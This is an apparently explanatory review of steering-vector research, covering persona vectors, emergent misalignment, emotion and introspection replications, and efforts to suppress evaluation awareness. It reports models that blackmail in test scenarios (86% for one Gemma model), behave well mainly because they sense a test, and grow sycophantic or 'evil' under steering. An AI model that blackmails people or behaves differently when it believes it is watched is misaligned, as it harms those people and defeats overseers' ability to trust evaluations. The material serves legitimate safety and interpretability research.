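Predicting the effects of training data is a harder test. Fine-tuning can change a model's character by accident. In Anthropic's experiments, training on wrong answers to mathematics problems made models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. To predict such changes, Chen and colleagues compared the answers in a dataset with the answers the model would have given itself:

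projection difference = (mean activation on the dataset's answers − mean activation on the model's own answers) · v

If the two means are (4, 3) and (3, 1), their difference is (1, 2). With the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8) from the introduction, the projection difference is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, so training on this dataset should strengthen the trait. Subtracting the mean for the model's own answers removes the effect of the questions, since a question about crime might raise the component along an "evil" vector whatever the answer is.

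The measure predicted well which datasets would induce which traits. It also worked on a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Models trained on the samples with the highest projection difference showed more of the trait than models trained on random samples, and models trained on the lowest typically showed less. The pattern held after a language model filtered out samples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining samples looked harmless, such as requests for romantic roleplay, which activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions, which promoted hallucination.

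However, the same data can move a model in different directions depending on the training method. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studied Qwen 2.5 models trained on insecure computer code. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, which is bad behaviour far beyond the training task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters, moved the activations toward a "misalignment persona" direction. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, moved them slightly away from it, with a mean cosine similarity of −0.07. Full fine-tuning on secure code had nearly the same effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the shift as gradual, with the cosine falling as LoRA gets more capacity and becoming negative at full fine-tuning.

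The projection difference depends only on the data and the model before fine-tuning, so it is the same for LoRA and full fine-tuning and cannot predict a difference between them. Measuring the activations' component along the persona vector during training would avoid this problem, but raw components are hard to compare between the two methods because full fine-tuning moved the activations about twice as far.

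### Natural, steerable and intractable traits

Chen and colleagues studied seven traits. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extended the method to 53, taken from research on psychotherapy, personality, teaching and AI agents. They steered two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 100. They sorted each trait by its baseline, which is the score without steering, and its gain, which is the increase at the highest strength they tested, averaged over layers:

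- A natural trait has a baseline of at least 70 and a gain of at most 10. The model already shows it.
- A steerable trait has a baseline below 70 and a gain of at least 10.
- An intractable trait has a low baseline and a low gain, or the method yields no usable vector because, for example, the model refuses to write examples.

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean gain |
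|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Primary teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| AI agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

Qwen3-8B has 28 steerable traits, 24 natural ones and 1 intractable one. For gpt-oss-20b, the counts are 18, 29 and 5. The table omits "evil" for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write evil examples.

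The natural traits are mostly those of a good assistant. All nine agent traits, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, are natural in both models, and so are empathy and trustworthiness in a clinician. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven clinician traits as desirable. These were the six that are natural in both models and an exploratory style of questioning, which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation. Steering produced the largest gains in exaggerated or unwelcome traits. In Qwen3-8B, hyperbole rose by 42 points, impoliteness by 41 and hallucination by 39. In gpt-oss-20b, hyperbole rose by 46 points and sycophancy by 33.

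Zeng and colleagues explain this pattern by arguing that post-training turns desirable traits into defaults, and that steering mainly amplifies departures from them. The scale's upper limit also explains part of the pattern. Because the scale ends at 100, a trait with a baseline of 95 can gain at most 5 points, so it cannot count as steerable however well its vector works. Zeng and colleagues also found that the baseline alone predicts 49 of the 53 labels in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. The labels therefore mostly reflect how a model behaves without steering. Subtracting the vectors for natural traits would better test whether steering can control them, but the study did not do this systematically.

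The boundaries between the labels are also rough. Setting the required gain at 5 or 15 points instead relabels up to ten traits per model. Zeng and colleagues count optimism in gpt-oss-20b as steerable, but its baseline of 76.0 and gain of 10.3 fit none of the three definitions.

The intractable traits are more informative because their scores had plenty of room to rise. Some of these failures come from the method rather than the model. A vector made on a less restricted relative of gpt-oss-20b raised the unmodified model's average evil score to as much as 61.6. The standard deviation was 44.4, close to the maximum possible for that average, so most answers must have scored either very high or very low. In some of the remaining refusals, the model's written reasoning began to develop harmful content, then returned to its safety policy.

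Traits that can be steered individually do not always combine. Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at once for all 171 pairs of general traits in Qwen3-8B. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, only one did in 67, and both weakened in 40. All 40 failures involved two steerable traits, such as evil and sarcasm. The vectors in these pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.24, compared with 0.13 in the pairs that combined well, so opposing vectors do not explain the failures. Two full-strength vectors together may push the model too far, and repeating the test at half strength would show whether this is right. Hewitt also showed that adding vectors need not add their concepts, but used vectors trained for that purpose, whereas Zeng and colleagues used ordinary ones.

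### Traits that form early in pretraining

Zeng and colleagues did not use comparison vectors, so it is unclear how much of each gain an arbitrary vector of the same size would have produced. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used them in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, which investigates when persona vectors first appear. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, before post-training turns it into an assistant. The developers of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, published copies saved throughout this stage, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested 17 of them.

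These early models do not follow instructions, so a system prompt would not work. Instead, Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a character called Alex as, for example, malicious or kind, and let the model continue a sentence about what Alex would do. They made vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. They may have existed earlier, but the method only works once the model can write coherent text. The evil vector had close to its full effect almost as soon as it could be made, whereas the humour vector barely steered the model even at the end of pretraining. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of random vectors and vectors made with shuffled labels, whose effects stayed near zero. This is better evidence that the effect depends on the trait than Zeng and colleagues offer, but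 it covers only four traits.

Vectors from early in pretraining also steered the finished assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training adjusts directions the model already has rather than building new ones. Lu and colleagues similarly describe the default assistant character as a mixture of many character types. However, the earliest vectors are only partly similar to the final ones. Their cosine similarity is about 0.3, which is well above the value near 0 for unrelated directions but still corresponds to an angle of more than 70 degrees.

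Different ways of making an evil vector also gave different directions. Vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories had cosine similarities below 0.5 with each other, although each made the model more evil in the other two formats. They also brought out different kinds of evil. For example, the dialogue vector rarely produced sadism. This agrees with Braun's finding that several distinct directions can steer one behaviour. A file labelled "evil" therefore contains only one of several possible evil vectors.

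Most of the results held up on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Its earliest public checkpoint, from 1.4% of the way through pretraining, already contained usable vectors. Humour vectors steered Apertus-8B better than they steered OLMo-3. The one large exception was that evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens, out of about 15 trillion, had almost no effect on the finished assistant. Whether an early vector still works after post-training therefore depends on the trait and the model.

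### Describing risk and taking it

In all of these studies except Sun and Zhang's, steering counts as successful if the model writes in character. In their study of risk-taking, Kocielnik and colleagues also measured whether steering changes what a model does. In one task, they asked the model how many of 32 face-down cards it would turn over, knowing that some cause a loss. In the other, they asked how many times it would pump up a balloon that could burst. They measured self-report with two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take specific risks, such as gambling.

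Kocielnik and colleagues' nine methods differ mainly in what they contrast. Two contrast instructions for a task, such as to turn over as many cards as possible or very few. Two compare the model's activations when it chose high numbers with its activations when it chose low ones. The other five use descriptions of a person, and one of these follows Chen and colleagues' method. Kocielnik and colleagues counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors.

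| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a person | 0 of 40 cases | 31 of 40 cases |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 cases | Weak, median of 1.8 standard deviations |
| Instructions for the task | 11 of 16 cases | 24 of 32 cases |

Each case is one method tested on one model with one task or questionnaire. Persona vectors, as Chen and colleagues define them, belong to the first row. They made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but did not make them take more risks, even at higher steering strengths.

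The vectors made from the model's own choices had by far the largest effect on behaviour, but they did not control risk-taking in general either. A vector made on one task kept only 7% of its effect on the other task.

Vectors built from task instructions seem to be the exception, since they moved both behaviour and self-report. To find out why, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 vectors for surface features, such as large quantities, and removed those components from the steering vectors. The task-instruction vectors then kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, while the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%. Much of the apparent boldness from task-instruction vectors was probably a preference for larger numbers, which counts as risk-taking in both tasks.

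The vectors for behaviour and self-report were nearly perpendicular, so Kocielnik and colleagues could combine them freely. Adding both vectors moved behaviour and self-report in the same direction in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-report vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model steered this way can describe itself as cautious while taking more risks, so a questionnaire is a poor way to check a model that someone may have steered.

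This seems to conflict with the Dictator Game result, where a persona vector changed how much money the model gave away. Two differences between the studies may explain it. Sun and Zhang made their vector from dilemmas about topics such as charitable giving, which closely resemble the game, whereas the persona descriptions in the risk study never mention either task. Their model also wrote a justification with its decision, so a change in how it wrote could have affected the amount. In the risk study, Kocielnik and colleagues read the probabilities of the possible numbers directly, without having the model write any text first. Testing the altruism vector this way would help to decide between these explanations. The risk study covers only one trait and single decisions, so it does not show that persona vectors generally leave behaviour unchanged.

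### How far to trust model judges

Apart from the risk study, most of this evidence depends on language models as judges, often at two stages. A judge helps select the answers used to build the vector, and the same judge then scores the steered model. If the judge mistakes dramatic language for malice, the vector will encode dramatic language, and the judge will score the steered model as malicious for using it.

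People have checked the judges, but mostly on easy cases. Two human raters agreed with the judge of Moskvoretskii and colleagues in 91% of comparisons, but the judge had scored one answer below 20 and the other above 70 in every comparison, so this doesn't help much in deciding whether a rise from 30 to 40 is real. In the study of 53 traits, gpt-oss-20b was both the judge and one of the two models tested. Zeng and colleagues compared its scores with those of GPT-4.1-mini on answers from a third model and found similar curves, but the comparison covered only three traits.

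Changing the judge can change the scores substantially. Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated their comparison of evil vectors with a DeepSeek model as the judge instead of GPT-4.1-mini. The vectors hardly changed, with cosine similarities of at least 0.93. But when they steered dialogues with the dialogue vector, the average evil score was about 20 with GPT-4.1-mini and 48 with DeepSeek. Averaged over the three formats, the dialogue vector was the weakest of the three with GPT-4.1-mini but the strongest with DeepSeek. Every vector worked according to both judges, so the scores are better evidence that steering has an effect than of how large the effect is.

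More specific questions can make a judge more accurate. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) compared an overall score for how well an answer fits a persona with separate scores for aspects such as stance and style. On the harder of two Big Five personality tests, a Qwen judge's accuracy on a strict measure was 0.36 with the overall score and about 0.62 with a score for stance or style alone.

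Better scoring of the text would not show whether a model acts in character. In a game where the model had earlier cost another player money, Sun and Zhang found that steering tripled its altruism rating but raised the compensation it offered by only 50%. In a trust game with a player who had previously betrayed the model, stronger steering with their forgiveness vector raised the forgiveness ratings but made the model's choices less forgiving. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence in small steps, and so it sent less money.

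Kocielnik and colleagues avoided the need for a judge by reading decisions from token probabilities, but this method is less reliable when models put little probability on valid answers. In the balloon task, the numbers that counted as valid answers had only about 4% of the total probability, because the models rarely replied with a bare number. Persona descriptions also had no effect on behaviour in the card task, where valid answers had 98% of the probability.

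## Which well-known steering demonstrations have outsiders reproduced?

Most of the vectors described so far came from open-weight models, so anyone can rerun the experiments. But three of the best-known steering demonstrations used Anthropic's closed Claude models: a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, vectors for emotions, and a model that sometimes detects vectors added to its activations. Outsiders have tried to reproduce these results on open models.

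An attempt to reproduce a result on a different model tests both whether the original result was correct and whether it holds for other models. If the attempt fails, either claim may be wrong. A success can also mislead, because the second model may show the same effect for a different reason.

### Golden Gate Claude and the Eiffel Tower Llama

Golden Gate Claude was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024. When a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic caused this behavior by turning up one feature of a sparse autoencoder, without asking for it in a prompt or fine-tuning the model.

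The first half of a sparse autoencoder, the encoder, reads an activation h and assigns each feature a number, its activity. The second half, the decoder, then rebuilds the activation from the active features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where f is a feature's activity and d is its vector. Training rewards the autoencoder for accurate rebuilding with few active features, so the features come without names. People label them by reading the texts that activate them most. The vector d of a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" then serves as a steering vector.

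An experimenter can add a fixed multiple of d or clamp the feature, as Anthropic did. Clamping holds the feature's activity at a chosen value c by adding (c − f)d, where f is its current activity. If c is 8 and f is 1, clamping adds 7d. If f is already 8, clamping adds nothing, whereas adding a fixed multiple of d would push the model further.

In November 2025, eighteen months after Anthropic's demonstration, an experimenter in Paris used the same approach to make Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly bring up the Eiffel Tower. The features came from autoencoders that other researchers had trained and shared. The experimenter knew of no earlier public reproduction.

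The hardest part was finding a usable steering strength. Weak steering had no visible effect, and strong steering produced strings such as "E E E E". The useful range between them was narrow, with an added vector about half as long as a typical activation, and it varied with the prompt. One strength made the model describe itself as a large metal structure when asked who it was, but had no obvious effect on a request for business ideas. A higher strength brought the tower into the business ideas but turned the answer to the first question into gibberish. Anthropic had reported using strengths of five to ten times a feature's highest natural activity. On Llama, about twice the highest natural activity worked best, and anything above roughly four times almost always made the text incoherent.

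To compare strengths, the experimenter borrowed a scoring method from Wu and colleagues' AxBench. A language model judges each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it mentions the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The harmonic mean combines the three scores:

combined score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and counts as 0 if any score is 0. An unsteered model with scores of 0, 2 and 2 has an ordinary average of 1.33, which would make leaving the model alone look like a good way to steer it. Its combined score is 0.

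On 400 prompts, the steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Its combined score was 0.44, while an unsteered Llama with a system prompt telling it to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer scored 1.67. The steering was also uneven. Any answer without a zero has a combined score of at least 1, so an average of 0.44 means that at least 56% of the answers scored zero on at least one of the three measures.

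Clamping made the model mention the tower more without lowering the other scores, although Wu and colleagues had found clamping less effective on Gemma. Penalising repeated words and sampling less randomly improved fluency. Steering eight features in several layers was only slightly better than steering one, perhaps because the features were redundant. By the end of the project, about 20% of prompts still scored zero on at least one measure.

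The experimenter did reproduce the basic demonstration, using a single feature to make an open Llama model fixate on a landmark. It is still unknown why Golden Gate Claude seemed so much more fluent. Claude 3 Sonnet may be larger, Anthropic may have had a better feature, or the method may have differed in ways that Anthropic did not publish. Nobody can measure the gap, because Anthropic's announcement gives sample answers rather than scores. Anthropic also describes its edit as "a precise, surgical change", but the same kind of edit made Llama less fluent.

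### Emotion vectors

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal directions for emotion concepts and that these affect its behaviour, whether or not the model feels anything. To find these directions, Anthropic had Claude write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions and recorded the activations characteristic of each emotion.

Anthropic did not release its code. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) rebuilt the experiments from the published description, using Llama 3.1 8B and 205,200 stories. To compute each emotion vector, Hong subtracted the mean activation over all stories from the mean over stories about that emotion, then removed the directions along which emotionally neutral texts vary most.

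The vectors detected emotions that a text only implied. For 9 of 12 short scenarios, such as the death of a dog, the intended emotion scored highest of the 12 emotions Hong compared. The vectors also responded to the meaning of numbers. The activation's component along the "afraid" vector grew as the dose of a painkiller in a prompt rose. Across six such prompts and four emotions, 19 of 24 trends went in the expected direction.

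Hong also had Llama choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Activities that activated pleasant emotions tended to have high ratings, much as in Claude. Finally, Hong added an emotion vector while Llama read the descriptions of half of the activities, to see whether their ratings changed.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
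|---|---|---|
| Correlation of a pleasant emotion with the ratings | 0.71 ("blissful") | 0.70 ("content") |
| Correlation of "hostile" with the ratings | −0.74 | −0.71 |
| Average change in rating when steering with the pleasant emotion | +212 | −4.6 |
| Average change in rating when steering with "hostile" | −303 | +0.7 |
| Correlation between an emotion's link to the ratings and its steering effect | 0.85 | −0.96 |

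The first two rows match closely, but the steering results do not. Steering moved the ratings in the expected direction for only 3 of 35 emotions, and the effects were tiny. Hong treats the correlation of −0.96 as confirmation of a strong causal structure, and it met Hong's success criterion because that criterion ignored the sign. But the vectors consistently had the opposite effect from the one in the original study, so this does not reproduce the original finding.

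Hong attributes the reversed sign to Llama's safety training, arguing that pleasant emotions make Llama reject unsafe activities so strongly that the average falls, even though the ratings of helpful activities rise. However, the blog version, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, includes a smaller first run on the same model, with 1,500 stories, in which all ten emotions tested had the expected sign. Safety training was the same in both runs, so it can't by itself explain why the sign changed.

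The explanation for the small effects is also incomplete. Hong points out that Llama's ratings span a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's because Llama's preferences are less decisive. But the effect of the pleasant emotion was about 46 times smaller, so the narrower range leaves a factor of about 13 unexplained.

Other replications also did better at finding emotion vectors than at steering with them. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues made emotion vectors for Apertus-8B and a small Gemma 4 model. The direction along which the vectors differ most correlated with valence (how pleasant an emotion is), with peaks of 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 for Claude. *Gemotions*, a replication on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, also recovered emotion vectors and tested steering in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. The unsteered model did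 so 86% of the time, and according to Dejan AI's *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models*, adding emotion vectors had only modest effects. The high baseline left little room for an increase but plenty for a decrease, so it does not fully explain the modest effects.

Wu and colleagues found the same split between detecting and steering with other concepts, as did Billa. The open-model results support Anthropic's claim that language models represent emotion concepts in an orderly way, but they give much less support to the claim that these representations drive behaviour.

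### Asking a model whether someone has steered it

The third demonstration tests whether a model can detect steering. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised the test in 2025, and Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes it. The experimenter makes a vector for a concept such as bread, tells the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. The experimenter adds the vector on some trials and nothing on others.

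*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude models can sometimes detect that a concept has been injected into their activations, and say so before their own text reveals the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms. Naming the concept is weak evidence of introspection by itself, because a vector for bread makes a model talk about bread, and the model may then infer the concept from its own words. Noticing the injection is stronger evidence, because the idea of bread has no obvious connection with the idea that someone has tampered with the model. Lindsey therefore gave weight to answers that reported the injection immediately.

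An independent researcher then tried the test on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest openly available Llama. In 400 trials with an injected vector, the model never met Lindsey's standard, and it raised no false alarms in 80 trials without one. It wrote coherently but did not mention the concept at low injection strengths, and it named the concept in the middle of nonsense at high ones. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training and is not a general property of large chat models.

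But Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, got a positive result on the same model. They tested 821 concepts, compared with two in the failed attempt, and searched more of the network. When they added the vector about a quarter of the way through the layers, 31.7% of Llama's usable answers reported an injection. When they added it just past the middle, the rate fell to 4.3%. There were no false alarms in 50 trials without an injection.

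The failed attempt searched only from just past the middle of the model to about four fifths of the way through. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama named the correct concept in only 0.7% of usable answers close to where the failed attempt ran most of its trials. At that rate, 400 trials would produce about three successes on average, and none about 6% of the time. Lindsey's standard is stricter, which made a complete failure even more likely. The null result is therefore weak evidence that Llama lacks the ability, and it shows how much results depend on where in the model an experimenter searches.

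The positive result should also be discounted, because Lederman and Mahowald counted only answers that were coherent or that denied having mental states. They excluded garbled text because it is not evidence about introspection. If half of the answers at some setting were garbled, a reported rate of 30% would be only 15% of all trials.

### What the detections mean

Lederman and Mahowald reproduced the basic effect but came to doubt that models can identify the injected concept. On Llama, the correct concept appeared in at most 12.9% of usable answers. On a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, 75% of wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the injected concept. If the model could partly identify the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept.

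Two further experiments on Qwen support the same interpretation. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped adding the vector before the model began to answer, it reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less often for vectors in the middle and later layers. Wrong guesses came around the twelfth word, while correct ones could come as late as the forty-third. They conclude that models detect that something unusual has happened and then guess what it was, and that continued steering makes the right word more likely. On this account, an answer that meets Lindsey's standard combines real detection with an ordinary steering effect.

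Sceptics doubt that models even detect the injection, because injecting a vector disturbs the model and might make it answer yes more often. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post, describes a test of whether injection also pushes answers to unrelated factual questions toward yes, and concludes that current open models do not meet the conditions for introspection. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of a general tendency to answer yes, but a clear one for questions worded like the original. Qwen often agreed that another model had received an injection. At one setting, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of usable answers and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. At the settings the researchers trusted most, it reported its own injections more often than it agreed to any of these other claims. At many other layers, it answered yes about another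 model as often as about itself.

Some evidence suggests that models detect more than they report. Lederman and Mahowald used the logit lens, as Billa did, to read the middle layers in trials where the models denied any injection. The probability of "yes" relative to "no" in those layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed the difference. *Latent Introspection* (2026) likewise reports internal signals of an earlier injection in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. But giving the models a document about introspection helped Qwen and cut Llama's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Because the results depend this much on the prompt, they are a poor basis for general claims about either model.

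*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues including Lindsey, defends the effect. It reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts, with the strongest detection when the model was playing its trained assistant character. The lack of false alarms is good evidence that the models do not answer yes at random. It does not rule out the sceptics' explanation, though, because trials without an injection contain no disturbance that could cause a false yes. Testing that explanation requires asking a disturbed model questions whose correct answer is no, as Lederman and Mahowald did.

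The broadest review so far is *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026). Shiller reran existing versions of the test on a wide range of models, examined how the answers relate to models' tendency to deny having mental states, and checked how much other explanations could account for. The results were "fairly messy". Other factors explained much of what had looked like introspection. Shiller thinks this generally weakens the case for introspection but doesn't settle it.

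Defenders can reply that the best closed models may be different, and the 20% for Claude Opus is consistent with this. Shiller accepts that outsiders cannot test the most likely candidates, but argues that researchers with access must now show that their models are different. That seems right, because once ordinary explanations account for similar results on open models, researchers need to control for them before treating the same behaviour in a closed model as something more. The gap between open and closed models may also be smaller than the failed Llama attempt suggested, since 12.9% correct names is not far from 20%, although the two figures were measured by different standards.

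### Why reproduction is difficult

In all three cases, outsiders had to fill in missing details. Hong lists six that Anthropic's emotion paper leaves out, including how to calculate the ratings and which activities to steer. The paper refers to steering at "the same middle layers", but Hong used one layer, which could explain some of the missing effect if Anthropic used several. Lederman and Mahowald had more to work from because Neev Parikh had already published code for repeating Lindsey's test on open models. Sharing code saves effort, but it can also pass a mistake from one replication to the next.

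An experimenter who tries too few combinations of layer and strength may miss a real effect, as probably happened with Llama 405B. Trying hundreds of combinations and reporting the best one overstates the effect, because some combinations do well by luck. The Eiffel Tower experimenter reduced this risk by tuning on half of the prompts and running the final evaluation on the other half.

Small errors in handling text can also change a result. Hong first found that only 9 of 171 emotion vectors promoted the emotion's own name. The code had looked for "excited" without a leading space, while the model's vocabulary mostly lists words with one. Correcting this raised the count to 57. Another error seems to remain, because the report gives "cosine similarities" between −1.5 and 2.0, while a true cosine can't exceed 1. Hong probably didn't divide the values by the activation's length. Chat templates,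 the markers each model family puts around conversation turns, create similar risks. Lindsey's test requires adding the vector starting at a particular point in the conversation, and that point falls on different tokens in different models.

The judges also differ in strictness. Lederman and Mahowald told Claude 3 Haiku to be extremely lenient in deciding whether a model had named the right concept. They found it sometimes too permissive, and in one experiment they searched for the exact word instead. The Eiffel Tower judge was sometimes too strict, giving no credit for references to Paris or a large metal structure. A difference of a few points between two replications may therefore come from the judges.

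Large models are also expensive to run, so outsiders often quantise them, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. The researcher who tested Llama 405B could afford only an 8-bit version and could not rule out that this disturbed the activations. *Gemotions* recovered emotion vectors from a 4-bit version of Gemma, so quantisation does not always destroy such directions. It might still weaken steering, and researchers could measure any such effect by running the same experiment on the full and quantised weights.

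Cost also discourages researchers from repeating experiments. The Llama result in *Latent Introspection* comes from a single random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. Relying on a single run is risky. The steering effect reversed sign between Hong's two runs, and the first run alone would have looked like a successful replication.

The published attempts probably make these demonstrations look easier to reproduce than they are, because many failures go unpublished. The null result on Llama 405B was worth writing up because it contradicted a famous claim, but a hobbyist who tries to copy Golden Gate Claude, gets "E E E E" and gives up usually leaves no record.

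## Does a vector work because of the concept it is named after?

The experimenter who makes a steering vector also names it, and the vector may change behaviour for reasons unrelated to that name. For example, an experimenter who subtracts activations for ordinary use from activations for tests will probably call the result an evaluation-awareness vector. If subtracting this vector makes a model misbehave more, one explanation is that the model had behaved well because it thought someone was testing it. Another is that the two sets of prompts also differed in tone, length or subject, and the vector contains those differences too. The behaviour may also have been so fragile that subtracting any vector of that size would have changed it.

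To distinguish between these explanations, experimenters usually add a comparison vector of the same length to the same model and check whether the behaviour changes as much.

### What a comparison vector can rule out

The most common control is a random vector, which is an easier test to pass than a vector made from real but unrelated contrast pairs. In a space of d dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√d along any fixed direction. With 1,024 dimensions, that is 1/32, or about 0.03, so a push of 10 in a random direction moves the model by only about 0.3 along the direction that matters for the behaviour. Vectors made from real text are less spread out. If they varied mostly within 50 dimensions, two unrelated ones would typically overlap by 1/√50, or about 0.14, which is more than four times as much.

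Neither kind of comparison vector reveals a flaw in the original pairs. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes such a flaw in a task where models judge whether one sentence follows from another ("entailment") or contradicts it. On the contradiction items, the models succeeded almost exactly when they answered "contradiction" and failed when they answered "entailment". The difference between failures and successes was therefore roughly

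v ≈ mean activation for "entailment" − mean activation for "contradiction"

which is a preference for one answer over the other. Pushing the model away from "entailment" repairs its mistakes on contradiction items and looks like better reasoning, until someone tests the entailment items. With a vector from principal component analysis, accuracy on those fell to 44.2%. A random vector has no such preference, so the flawed vector would beat it easily. The paper suggests balancing successes and failures within each class, removing the directions that promote the answer words, or swapping the labels in the template.

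### A model with a known answer

In most steering experiments, nobody knows how the model would behave without the concept in question. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues solved this problem by training a model with a known difference in behaviour. The behaviour they chose, writing type hints, is harmless and easy to count. Type hints are optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds.

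Hua and colleagues continued a model's pretraining on documents describing it as using type hints during evaluation but not during deployment (ordinary use), then trained it to behave that way. Steering with an evaluation-awareness vector made the model write code as it would in deployment, even during an evaluation. The researchers had made the vector from the model before this training, so the vector could not simply encode the new habit.

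This is the best evidence that such a vector can work through the concept it is named after. But it is less useful for audits because Hua and colleagues created the link between awareness and behaviour themselves, and an auditor wants to know whether an ordinary model has such a link.

In a related experiment, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained a model to produce a marker when it takes a situation to be an evaluation. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker on every dataset. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Many evaluation-awareness vectors contrast deployment with evaluation, so they may not capture the distinction the model makes. Vectors also affected the marker less than prompts did.

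Anthropic used similar vectors in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to a summary of Hua and colleagues' paper, the model gave no misaligned answers in the safety tests but mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time, so its good behaviour could have been a response to the tests. Hua writes that Anthropic steered the model with features from sparse autoencoders and with contrast pairs, such as statements that a scenario was fictional or real. The model then mentioned being tested less often, but different vectors had conflicting effects on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic used the approach again for Claude Opus 4.6.

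This question has since become more pressing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports evaluation awareness linked to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Steering could provide that estimate if researchers could trust it to change awareness and little else.

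### A book on a shelf

In spring 2026, Joseph Bloom's team at the UK AI Security Institute tried Anthropic's approach on GLM-5 and published the results as *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*. GLM-5 was a sensible choice because the team had already found signs that it behaves differently in tests that tempt it to misbehave. They used a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone.

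According to Smith's AI-generated news article, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, the team compared vectors built from contrasts between evaluation and deployment with vectors that had nothing to do with evaluation. One of the unrelated vectors, made from two sentences about someone placing a book on the bottom or top shelf, changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector designed to suppress evaluation awareness. The team steered all layers at once, as Anthropic had, and checked that the model could still do mathematics and call software tools.

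The effect of the book vector also depended on its sign. Steering toward the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering toward the top shelf led to none and made the model frequently say that it was in an evaluation. The changes did not always grow steadily with steering strength. A single vector could also make the model mention being tested less often and, in the answers that did not mention a test, misbehave less often. If steering only hid the test from a model that behaves well when it thinks it is being tested, misbehaviour should have become more common.

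The book vector has a large effect, so an equally large effect from an evaluation-awareness vector is weak evidence about evaluation awareness. Similarly, if many patients in a drug trial recover after taking a placebo, that is a reason to doubt that the drug caused the recoveries, and a reason to keep the placebo group. Smith therefore misunderstands the purpose of a baseline in concluding that unrelated vectors are unsuitable because they are not neutral, and in suggesting that laboratories rely on them less.

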